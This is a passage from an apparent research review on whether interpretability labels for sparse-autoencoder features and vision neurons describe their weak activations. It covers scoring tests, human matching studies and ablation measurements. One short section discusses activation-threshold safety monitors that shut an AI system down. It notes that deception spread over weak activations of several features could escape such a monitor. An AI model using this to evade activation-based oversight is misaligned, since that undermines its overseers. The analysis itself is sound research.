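In detection, the scorer predicts only whether a passage activates the feature. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a test in which the scorer also predicts how strongly. They wanted detectors of AI-written text whose decisions an auditor can check, so they needed to discard features with unreliable labels. For each feature, they ranked documents by peak activation, divided them into quantile bins and added a separate bin for documents that did not activate the feature. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote a label of at most 20 words from ten documents spread over the bins. It then used the label to predict the bin of each of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins.

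A label that fits only the strongest documents should do badly on this test, because the scorer would predict that the feature is inactive on documents in the lower bins. The test is also stricter than detection because a label that correctly identifies when a feature is active can still score poorly if nothing in the text indicates how strong the activation will be.

Dugan and colleagues applied the test to about 65,500 features from SAEs on four layers of Gemma 2 2B, a smaller version of Gemma 2 9B. On a broad collection of human and AI writing, 51% of the features scored above 0.7 and 14% above 0.85. On academic peer reviews, only 34% of features from the same SAEs scored above 0.7. The bins may explain part of this difference, because they are quantiles of each feature's activations on the corpus in use. If a feature responds mainly to cooking, peer reviews will produce only weak activations,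 and these will fill every bin, including the top one.

Marking tokens could also affect the scores. Dugan and colleagues mark each token whose activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum. Strongly activating documents will tend to contain more marked tokens, so the scorer could guess some bins without using the label, much as Chen's counting rule did on Neuronpedia's test items. Scoring each feature with another feature's label would show how much the marks contribute to the scores.

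Some labels were still too broad when examples were sampled from every bin, as in EleutherAI's "stop" example. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some of the labels into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the feature's activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect. The others, to varying degrees, covered the activating text but also matched text that did not activate the feature. Spreading the activating examples over the distribution improves the test of recall, but a label's measured precision depends on which non-activating examples the test includes.

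### Expert judgements of stratified examples

All these tests use a language model as the scorer. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool that lets people check labels against examples from the whole activation range. They applied it to 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B, with 20 activating examples per feature, five from each of four quantiles of activation strength. Each feature had three labels from different language models, and each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

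Three interpretability researchers sorted features into categories. They called a feature well explained only if the label matched the pattern across all of its activating examples, and noisy if the examples had no coherent pattern. Each researcher assigned final categories to about 90 to 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. By this method, 43% to 46% of all features were noisy. This is a rough estimate, because the classifier's categories agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the paper's authors prepared with help from an AI model.

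Kim and colleagues used the reference set of 233 features to test how well the automated scores would have done without the experts. Sorting by scores alone identified 10% of the noisy features and put 58% of them in the well-explained category. Each expert's sorting, including the classifier's extension, identified between 67% and 87% of them. The score-based rule accepted labels with an average score above 0.35, although random guessing gives about 0.5, so a stricter cut-off might have identified more of the noisy features.

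Kim and colleagues did not repeat the exercise with top examples only, so their results can't show how much the stratified sample changed the experts' judgements. If many of the noisy features had a clear pattern in their strongest quarter, they would have passed a check of top examples. If they looked incoherent even there, the choice of examples would have made little difference.

### Current scoring pipelines

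Pipelines published in 2026 choose their examples in different ways, so a reader can't assume that any particular score is based on stratified sampling. Van der Ben and colleagues still take the activating examples for their detection test only from the top of the distribution. De Schamphelaere and colleagues use only the strongest passages to write their corpus-based labels, but test them over the whole range. Dugan and colleagues stratify the examples for both writing and testing labels. Kim and colleagues did the same for the labels they generated themselves, but also took two labels per feature from Neuronpedia, whose explainers had received different inputs.

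Even with a better sampling rule, a single feature's score varies randomly from one draw of examples to the next. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the activating examples for their detection test, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores on Pythia-160M and 7% on Apertus-8B.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that every paper report its corpus and the corpus's size, the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, and the number of independent draws. Corpus size determines how extreme a "top" example is, so two papers that both test on the ten strongest examples could cover very different parts of the distribution. Van der Ben and colleagues' own corpora each had 320,000 tokens, in 10,000 sequences of 32. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would be active on about 32 of those tokens, so its ten strongest activations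 would be the top third of the distribution. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues searched, the same feature would have about 1,000 activations, and the ten strongest would be the top 1%.

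## Reading features at every activation level

A low score on weakly activating passages shows that a label fails there, but not what those passages contain. They might be closely related to the strongest examples or have nothing in common with them. Some researchers have read examples from the whole activation range to find out.

### An Arabic-script feature at different strengths

Bricken and colleagues began with SAE features whose subject a simple program could recognise. One was active on Arabic script. Arabic has its own set of characters, so the program could estimate how much more likely any token was in Arabic text than in the dataset as a whole.

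Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the label "Arabic script" has a recall of 0.81. Above an activation of 5, 98% of the tokens are Arabic. Where the feature is barely active, only 25% are. The label fits these weak activations poorly, but 25% is still nearly 200 times Arabic's share of the training data, so even the faintest activations carry a lot of information about the script.

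Some of the apparent misses are errors in the test. For a feature that was active on DNA sequences, the test accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, and it rejected many of the weakly activating tokens. Bricken and colleagues read a sample of these disagreements and found that the feature had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. The test had rejected the others for reasons such as a space inside the sequence. For a Hebrew feature, some strongly activating tokens failed the test because they were spaces or punctuation marks, which Hebrew shares with other scripts. But that feature was also weakly active on other languages, which is a real mismatch with its label.

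Bricken and colleagues suggest another possible cause of inconsistent weak activations, which is that the SAE may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the ideal one. Suppose the angle is $\theta$, the intended concept is present with strength $a$, and an unrelated signal at right angles to it has strength $u$. With a threshold $c$, the activation is roughly

$$f = \max(0,\; a\cos\theta + u\sin\theta - c)$$

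If $\theta$ is 10 degrees and $c$ is 1, a concept of strength 10 on its own gives an activation of 8.8, and an unrelated signal of strength 10 on its own gives 0.7. The strong activations would then be almost purely about the concept, while many weak ones would come from something else. In that case the label is a good description of what the feature is meant to represent, and those weak activations are errors in the SAE.

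A second model, which Bricken and colleagues trained on the same data from a different random start, gives some support for this. Its SAE had a very similar Arabic feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first model's feature, but fewer of its weakest activations were on non-Arabic text. So at least part of the first feature's weak activity on non-Arabic text seems to be an accident of one training run.

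### Blinded ratings

Unlike most features, these were easy to check by program. For a broader sample, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated a mixture of SAE features and neurons blind. The team divided each unit's activation range into eleven equally wide bands, and Jermyn separately rated how well each sampled band fitted the hypothesis suggested by the whole unit. The rubric also covered his confidence in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and whether it matched the tokens that the unit made the model more likely to produce.

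Jermyn rated 412 bands from 162 features and neurons. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis. Among features, weaker bands were less consistent with the hypothesis than stronger ones.

The median of 12 is weak evidence about the weakest activations, because only about one rating in eleven came from the lowest band. If all of those ratings had been 0, the median would hardly have changed. The comparison with neurons is more reliable because features and neurons went through the same procedure, although a single rater did all the rating.

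The team rated examples from the full activation range because polysemantic neurons can seem to respond to only one thing if you look only at their top examples. If a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on citations and 8 on Korean text, and citations are common, its twenty strongest passages will all be citations.

Their search for an Arabic neuron found only one with any Arabic among its top twenty examples, which comprised eighteen passages in English, one in Arabic and one in Cyrillic. Yet the Arabic feature's direction had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. Someone who read the top twenty examples for every neuron in the layer would have found almost no sign that the model represented Arabic script.

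For features that respond to only a few tokens, researchers can replace ratings with counts. Cunningham and colleagues counted the tokens in each activation range of one SAE feature and found mostly apostrophes, especially at high activations. But the feature did not activate on some apostrophes, and other features responded to contractions such as "I'll" and "don't".

### One neuron, several datasets

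Top examples also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron.

In a set of Quora questions, the top-activating sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In a set of novels, they described characters taking something out of a bag or a pocket. Each list on its own would have supported a confident label. The researchers annotated 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

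This is partly a problem of activation level. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared datasets in pairs, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. Pooling two such datasets would have left only one pattern in the top ten, with the other pattern somewhere among the weaker activations.

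The top lists showed clear patterns even for random directions. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one small cluster. A few unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the layer's 768 neurons. Removing the most unusual 10% of sentences did not remove the illusion.

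Reading the whole activation range in one dataset would have only partly solved the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would give across all four, so some neurons do track something general, but most trends held in only some of the datasets.

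The BERT experiment studied neurons rather than SAE features, and it used one activation per sentence, while later work uses one per token. But a related problem occurs with SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labels mainly reflected top examples from one or a few languages and missed weaker examples, which lowered the labels' recall.

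### Grading the Golden Gate Bridge feature

No list of characters identifies text about a bridge, so Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations for each of four SAE features, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature, on this scale:

| Grade | Relation between the label and the activating text |
|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text |
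| 2 | The label is loosely related to the text, or related to the context near it |
| 1 | The label is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the context |
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole context |

They then plotted the grades against activation strength. The strongest activations all matched the labels closely, and the match got worse as the activations got weaker. They had picked these four features because their labels were straightforward, so choosing difficult cases doesn't explain the decline.

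Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons why a feature's weak activations fit its label less well. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present. Or the feature might be strongly active on central examples and weakly active on related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks for a Golden Gate Bridge feature. In either case, the weak activations carry information that a better label would include. The weak activations might also be partly noise, either because the SAE separates concepts imperfectly or because features interfere with one another when their directions are not at right angles. Finally, the label might be slightly wrong in a way that is only visible at low activations.

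These explanations are hard to tell apart for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The directions closest to it include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sites. Weak activity on text about Alcatraz could mean that the feature represents San Francisco landmarks in general, or it could be interference from a neighbouring direction.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objected to the feature's name, drawing on these same grades. It compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which names water after something that happens only in extreme cases. The post also criticised how Anthropic displayed the feature. The examples came from activation bands of equal width, so readers couldn't tell that some bands held far more activations than others. The post proposed printing each band's share of the activations next to its examples.

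The criticism is right about the name if the estimate from the graph is roughly correct. But a grade of 0 only means that a passage is unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge, and such passages could still be related to each other. A passage about the Eiffel Tower might get a 0 for "Golden Gate Bridge" and a 3 for "famous landmarks". Templeton and colleagues mention similar bridges and other monuments among the weaker activations, which is compatible with many low grades. To find out how much of the weak activity is really unrelated, someone would have to grade the same passages against a broader label.

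### Weighting activations by their size

In a comment on the post, a reader who had worked with its author on earlier research objected to counting every activation equally, because removing small activations changes the model's predictions less than removing large ones. The reader suggested dividing the summed activation on text about the bridge by the feature's total activation.

This helps a name only if the activations that fit it are much stronger than the others. If a tenth of the activations fit, they make up half of the total only when they are on average nine times as strong as the rest. Many distributions are not that uneven. If activations follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, the share of the total that comes from activations above a level $t$ is

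$$\left(1+\frac{t}{m}\right)e^{-t/m}$$

For the strongest tenth of activations, $t$ is about $2.3m$ and the share is 33%. If a bridge feature had this distribution and its name fitted only the strongest tenth, two thirds of its summed activation would be on text the name didn't fit.

The method comes from vision research. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examined a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to curves at a particular angle. Nick Cammarata labelled over 800 images from all levels of activation without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The neuron's positive activations roughly followed an exponential distribution, and strong ones were too rare to see on an ordinary plot of how often each level occurred. When activations were weighted by size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

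The other 45% falls on images that Cammarata didn't label as curves, even though this is one of the most closely studied neurons in any network. The researchers attribute that 45% to labelling errors and noise. They have some evidence for this, because visualisations of what excited the neuron showed faint curves in many of those images. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues report that most of the summed activation falls on Arabic text.

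Weighting activations by size is therefore a reasonable reply for the Arabic feature but a weaker one for the bridge feature. It also assumes that larger activations affect the model more. Bricken and colleagues could argue for this in detail only for their one-layer model, where each feature has a nearly linear effect on the output, and they concede that the argument for larger models isn't conclusive.

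### Counting only strong activations

In the same discussion, the post's author also suggested treating a feature as active only when it exceeds about half of its maximum. An earlier finding by Templeton and colleagues supports a milder version of this. Rounding small activations down to zero made features fit their labels better at the weak end without adding much to the SAE's error. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a similar rule in its test, where a language model judges whether a label fits each example but sees marks only on the most active tokens and others above a threshold.

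Choosing a threshold is difficult. Some features have activation distributions with two humps, and a cut-off between the humps would be a natural choice. *ContextBench* (2025), a set of test tasks that includes 205 hand-picked SAE features, contains some two-humped features because earlier work had described them as especially high quality. An exponential distribution has no gap of this kind, so any cut-off is arbitrary. A threshold of half the maximum also changes with the size of the dataset. Among $N$ exponentially distributed activations, only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ exceed half of the largest one, which is 1% of 10,000 activations but 0.1% of a million.

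A threshold also has a drawback that one can't see by looking only at the activations above it. The post gives the example of a safety monitor that shuts an AI system down when Claude's "code error" feature becomes active. Without a threshold, many things that aren't code errors would set off the monitor, but a high threshold would make it miss real errors that activate the feature weakly.

An alarm that reacted to any activation of the Arabic feature would be wrong for 19% of the tokens that set it off, while one that required an activation above 5 would be wrong for about 2%. But the stricter alarm would miss every Arabic token with a weaker activation, as well as those on which the feature is inactive. In a few random examples, the feature was inactive on five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", where a second Arabic feature was active instead. Such misses hardly matter for finding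 Arabic documents, since one strong activation in a document is enough, but they matter much more for finding a bug that affects only a few tokens.

Misses can even outnumber hits. Strong activations of the curve neuron almost always meant a curve, but most of the images Cammarata labelled as curves appeared to activate it weakly or not at all. Labelling errors explain part of this, so Cammarata and colleagues declined to publish a recall figure. Templeton and colleagues checked the bridge feature for misses and found it strongly active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. That is an easy test, because those sentences are directly about the bridge. A harder test, suggested in the post, would be to search a large body of text for the bridge's name and plot the feature's activation on every match.

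The reader who proposed weighting by size also objected to thresholds because something like deception might be represented by weak activations of several features at once, with none strong enough to count. A monitor that ignored everything below half the maximum would never detect it.

### Finding the odd passage out

Most of this evidence concerns a handful of features that researchers chose for their clear labels. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested weak activations without labels. They showed a judge five short passages, four that activated an SAE feature and one that didn't, and asked which was the intruder. The four activating passages always came from the same decile of the feature's activations, so each decile got its own score. The SAEs came from four layers of the language model SmolLM2 135M.

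The two researchers judged passages for 56 features themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy was lower for weakly activating passages but stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it was above 75% even in the lowest deciles, while for the other features it fell more steeply. Language models gave similar results, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

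This result is better evidence that typical weak activations have something in common than Jermyn's ratings are, because the passages came from deciles. A label written from the top examples might still not fit the weak activations, because a feature could have one clear pattern at high activations and a different one at low activations and still do well in every decile.

Paulo and Belrose tested for this by using five passages that all activated the feature and taking the intruder from a different activation decile than the other four. When four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. It would have been right only about 20% of the time if weakly and strongly activating passages had the same content. It did better when the intruder didn't activate the feature at all, which suggests that weakly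 activating text usually falls between the strongest examples and unrelated text in content.

In the reverse test, with four passages from the lowest decile and one from the highest, Llama chose the strong passage only about 13% of the time, less often than it would have by guessing. A likely reason is that the weak passages differed more from one another, so one of them usually looked like the odd one out.

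## Human prediction of strong and weaker activations in vision models

Only two people judged passages in the intruder test. Vision researchers have run a related test on far more people, with images in place of a written label. Participants look at the images that activate a unit most and then predict its response to new ones. The new images can come from lower in the distribution, so the test can measure how well top examples help people predict weaker activations.

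### The matching task

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this test to compare nine image models. They studied the models' own units, not SAE features. In a convolutional network, a unit is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and its activation is its average response over all positions.

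In each trial, the right side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, and the left side shows nine from the opposite end of its range. Between them are two new images, one from each end. The participant picks the one that fits the right-hand set better. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would score 0.5 on average. Many of these units can have negative activations, so the left-hand images often produce strongly negative activations. An SAE feature has no such images, because its activation is never negative.

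In the standard version, the test images are almost as extreme as the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the roughly 1.28 million photographs in the ImageNet training set by how strongly they activated the unit. They took the reference images from the top 180 and the strongly activating test images from the next 20, so every strongly activating test image is among the top 0.02%.

Another version replaces the reference photographs with synthetic images, which an algorithm produces by adjusting pixels until the unit's activation is very high.

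### Similar scores for nine models

The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million labelled photographs, others on 400 million captioned images. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks, roughly 30 per unit in each version of the task.

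Zimmermann and colleagues had reasons to expect scale to make models easier to interpret. Models trained on more data make decisions more like those of humans, which might mean that they rely on patterns people recognise. Larger models also have more units, so fewer concepts need to share a unit.

With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and neither model size nor dataset size improved the score. People scored lower on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B, the most recent designs, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Most differences between models were not statistically significant. Synthetic reference images led to lower scores than photographs for all seven models tested with them.

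The absence of a gain is less conclusive than the number of responses suggests. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3. The models differ in design as well as size, and an average can hide changes within a model. In the two models trained on captioned images, later layers scored higher than early ones, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.64 between depth and score. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large training sets might make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

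### Less extreme test images

They then repeated the experiment on two of the models, using less extreme test images but still taking the reference images from the top of the distribution. The ranks below are approximate, calculated from the size of the training set.

| Version | Source of the strongly activating test image | Rank among 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the reference images | 181 to 200 |
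| Medium | 99th percentile | about 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | about 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | about 192,000 |

Accuracy fell sharply between the easy and medium versions and continued to fall after that. Zimmermann and colleagues call the drop "drastic" but show the averages only in a chart. With synthetic reference images, which they tested on only one of the two models, accuracy fell almost to chance. By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units appeared at every difficulty level, but the decline was similar when they counted only those 63.

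The drop at the 99th percentile is the most striking, because an image there still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. People apparently can't reliably recognise other strongly activating images after seeing nine photographs from the extreme top. Even the very hard version uses images from around the top 15%, so the experiment doesn't test the middle of the distribution.

Part of the drop could be due to a smaller difference in activation between the two test images. As the strongly activating image moved down from the top of the distribution, the weakly activating one moved up from the bottom. This would make the choice harder even for someone who had correctly identified the unit's pattern. The detection tests on language models avoid this problem because they compare passages from every decile with the same non-activating passages.

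Almost every unit became harder to predict as the test images became less extreme, but the size of the drop varied and was not strongly related to the unit's score on the most extreme images. Units that score higher on those images can still score higher on average on weaker ones. For example, if two groups of units start at 0.9 and 0.7 and both lose 0.15 on average, the first group is still ahead. But some units that were easy to predict on the most extreme images became hard to predict on weaker ones, and a test that uses only the most extreme images can't identify them. With about 30 responses per unit, a score of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07, so some of the variation between units is chance.

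Sparser units were not easier to predict either. Zimmermann and colleagues measured sparseness as the share of positions at which a unit's activation was zero or below, averaged over many images, and as the share of images on which it was zero or below everywhere. Both measures were at most weakly related to the scores. The scores came from the easy version, the only one that covered all nine models. A dense unit's score could match a sparse unit's on extreme images but fall much more on weaker ones, and this analysis would not detect the difference.

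### Answers by elimination

People can also solve the task without understanding what activates the unit. If all nine left-hand images show corn and one of the test images does too, the other must be the correct answer, whatever the right-hand images have in common.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000, which give little information about what activates the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

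The true baseline is therefore above 0.5 and differs between models, which can change their ranking. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored about 83% and ViT-B/32 about 80%, but Colin and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 was 27 points above. Subtracting the baseline is a rough correction, because the two sources of correct answers don't simply add up. Someone who sees the pattern in the right-hand images doesn't need to use elimination.

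In the harder versions, too, a score of 60% on ResNet-50 could come entirely from elimination, with no help from the top images. But elimination probably gets harder as well, because the weakly activating test image no longer comes from the same extreme as the left-hand references. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing this shortcut rather than from a difference between strong and weaker activations. Running the control at each percentile would separate the two effects.

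### Different patterns at different strengths

Zimmermann and colleagues considered an objection to the harder versions of their task. The distribution of a unit's activations might have two peaks, a large one at ordinary levels and a small one at the top, each corresponding to a different kind of behaviour. The reference images would then illustrate one kind and the test images the other, so participants would have no fair chance of answering correctly.

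They reply that the distributions have a single peak and taper off smoothly, so they expect images at the 95th percentile to reflect much the same behaviour as those at the top. As evidence, they show the distributions of 15 randomly chosen units. All 15 are from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two models used in the harder versions.

For those 15 units, the plots rule out a separate cluster of extreme activations. They don't show that strong and weaker activations have the same cause, because a mixture of two patterns can also have a single peak. Suppose a unit responds to two equally common kinds of image, A and B. Its activations on each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the average for A is two standard deviations higher. The combined distribution has one peak. About 99% of the images with activations more than one standard deviation above A's average are of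 kind A, but images with activations halfway between the two averages are evenly split between A and B. A participant who saw only the top images would learn nothing about B, and a plot of the activations would not show that anything was missing.

The objection also matters less here than it did for Zimmermann and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the harder task was fair to participants. If the weaker activations reflect different behaviour, the task may be unfair, but the low score is still valid evidence that top examples misrepresent the unit.

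### Neurons and dictionary features

If units mix several patterns, separating the patterns should make the task easier. In an earlier study with 481 participants, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with dictionary features. These features came from non-negative matrix factorization, a simpler relative of the SAE that approximates activations as sums of a few non-negative parts.

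The researchers tested 80 neurons in each of two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16, along with a matching direction for each neuron. To find that direction, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, split the activity of its whole layer on those images into ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest. In two of the three experiments, they chose left-hand images from the same categories as the right-hand ones, such as pictures of monkeys on both sides, to try to keep participants from answering by elimination. They considered this only partly successful.

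| Experiment | Accuracy for neurons | Accuracy for dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features were easier to predict than neurons in all three experiments. ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than VGG16 on dictionary features, but the two models did not differ significantly on neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only neurons, so their study might have missed differences between models.

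The 481-person study tested only strong activations. The right-hand images came from the top 150 for each neuron or direction, the left-hand ones in the original task came from the bottom 20, and no version used mid-range test images. The method also favours the top of the distribution, because each direction comes from the 300 images that activate one neuron most. A direction chosen to describe those images should make them look coherent. The higher scores don't show whether the direction's weaker activations fit the same pattern.

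### Model size and the harder task

The two models in the harder versions were ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. They have the same basic design and differ mainly in training. ResNet-50 learned to classify about 1 million ImageNet photographs, while CLIP ResNet-50 learned to match 400 million images with their captions. Comparing them might therefore provide some evidence about the effect of training data, but almost none about the effect of model size.

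The finding that scale brings no improvement therefore comes only from test images at the extreme top and bottom of each unit's activations. If larger models had more units whose weaker activations differed from their top examples, people could still score about 80% on the easy version for every model. Running the 95th-percentile version on GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B would test this more directly, though their different designs would still complicate the result. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later automated the task and applied it to 835 models.

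The main experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* removes the choice between two images, so people cannot answer by elimination. Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers and showed 377 people each feature's most activating images, with heatmaps marking where it was active. People then either described the feature or clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active. The new images seem to have been sampled at random and each paired with the features that mattered most to the model's prediction on it. A new image did not have to be among a feature's most activating, but this selection still favours strong activations.

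Five of the six models were of similar size, so the study has only one comparison of sizes within the same design. People's score for clicking in the right place was 86 with the larger of two conventionally trained transformers and 80 with the smaller, where chance is 50. The two models had almost identical scores for how well people's descriptions fitted the top images.

Colin and colleagues also excluded every feature that was active on more than 10% of image patches, the small squares a transformer divides an image into. This removed about 7 to 90 candidate features per model. If larger models have more features with broad, dense activity, a comparison that excludes them can't detect the difference.

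## How much weak activations affect a model's output

A label that missed a feature's weak activations would leave little of the model's behaviour unexplained if those activations barely affected its output. Researchers can test whether they do by changing activations inside a model and measuring how its output changes. The most direct measurement was made on ResNet-50, one of the two image models on which people had trouble predicting less extreme activations.

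### Switching off one channel at a time

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set ResNet-50's channels to zero one at a time, a procedure known as ablation. A channel is what the matching task called a unit. After each ablation, they ran the ImageNet validation images through the network and recorded two things for every image: whether the network still named the right category, and how much its loss changed. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the right category a lower probability. The impact of channel $k$ on image $x$ averages the two changes:

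$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c(x)-c_{-k}(x)}{\sum_{x'} c(x')} + \frac{L_{-k}(x)-L(x)}{\sum_{x'} L(x')}\right)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the loss, and the subscript $-k$ marks the network without the channel. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the $N$ images from the strongest activation to the weakest. The top impact is the share of the total absolute impact that falls on the first fraction $\beta$ of that ranking:

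$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i\le \beta N}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i\le N}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

If all images contributed equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact. The table gives measured averages, except in the last column, which is calculated for a hypothetical channel whose activations follow an exponential distribution and whose impact on each image is proportional to its activation.

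| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels | Hypothetical channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| Top 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 33.0% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

An image in the top 0.03% has more than eight times the impact of an average image, but there are only 15 such images, and together they account for about 0.25% of a channel's impact. MILAN, an automatic labeller, uses that number of images to write a label. CLIP-Dissect, another automatic labeller, uses the top 100 images, which account for 1.5%. Images between the top tenth and the middle of the ranking account for the largest share, 46%.

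The averages over all channels are close to those of the hypothetical channel, except that the weaker half of the images matters somewhat more in the real network. The comparison shows that top images can account for little of the total impact even when impact is proportional to activation, because there are so few of them. It doesn't show that real channels work in this simple way, since the layers differ a lot.

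The measure may overstate the share of weaker activations for two reasons. First, it adds up absolute values, so an activation that hurts the network's answer counts as much as one that helps. If weak activations were noise that pushed answers in random directions, their total measured impact would still be large. Second, the accuracy term depends on how close the network was to changing its answer, so a tiny change on a borderline image can affect accuracy more than a large change on an easy one.

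### Describing a channel as a weighted sum

A channel's weaker activations can also come from different subjects than its strongest ones. One channel in ResNet-50's last group of layers responds most strongly to images of snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Labelling methods that use only the top images miss the dogs. Another channel responds to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varies with the level, so "bird" is a reasonable label throughout.

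Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a channel as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, and $w_i$ is its weight. A weighted sum of these probabilities, with a large weight on skiing and a smaller one on dogs, can match a channel that responds strongly to skiing and weakly to dogs. The probabilities come either from the dataset's category labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The method fits the weights to activations from the whole range, then builds a list of up to ten concepts, adding one only if it raises the correlation with the true activations by more than 0.02. Descriptions of channels in the last group of layers averaged between four and five concepts.

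They tested the descriptions on 10,000 new images without oversampling the top ones. A second SigLIP model estimated how likely each concept was to be present, which gave a predicted activation for every image. One score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. The other, the ablation score, puts the predictions into the network in place of the true activations:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x)-L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x)-L(x)|}$$

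$L_{\text{mean}}$ is the loss when the channel's average activation replaces its true activation on every image. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for every image scores 0. The table includes Network Dissection, an older method that matches a channel's strongest activations to labelled parts of images.

| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
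| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, category labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 |

The best weighted sums had twice the correlation of the best earlier method and more than three times its ablation score. Covering the weaker activations probably explains only part of the improvement, because a description with four or five concepts and fitted weights can be more accurate than a single label at any level of activation. Using related models to write and test the descriptions also raised the correlation. It fell to 0.296 when a model from a different family did the testing, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.173.

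Even at the best ablation score, replacing a channel with its description removes only about 7% of the disturbance caused by replacing it with a constant. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many channels have no simple description, though better descriptions or a better testing model would raise the score.

### Why stronger activations should matter more

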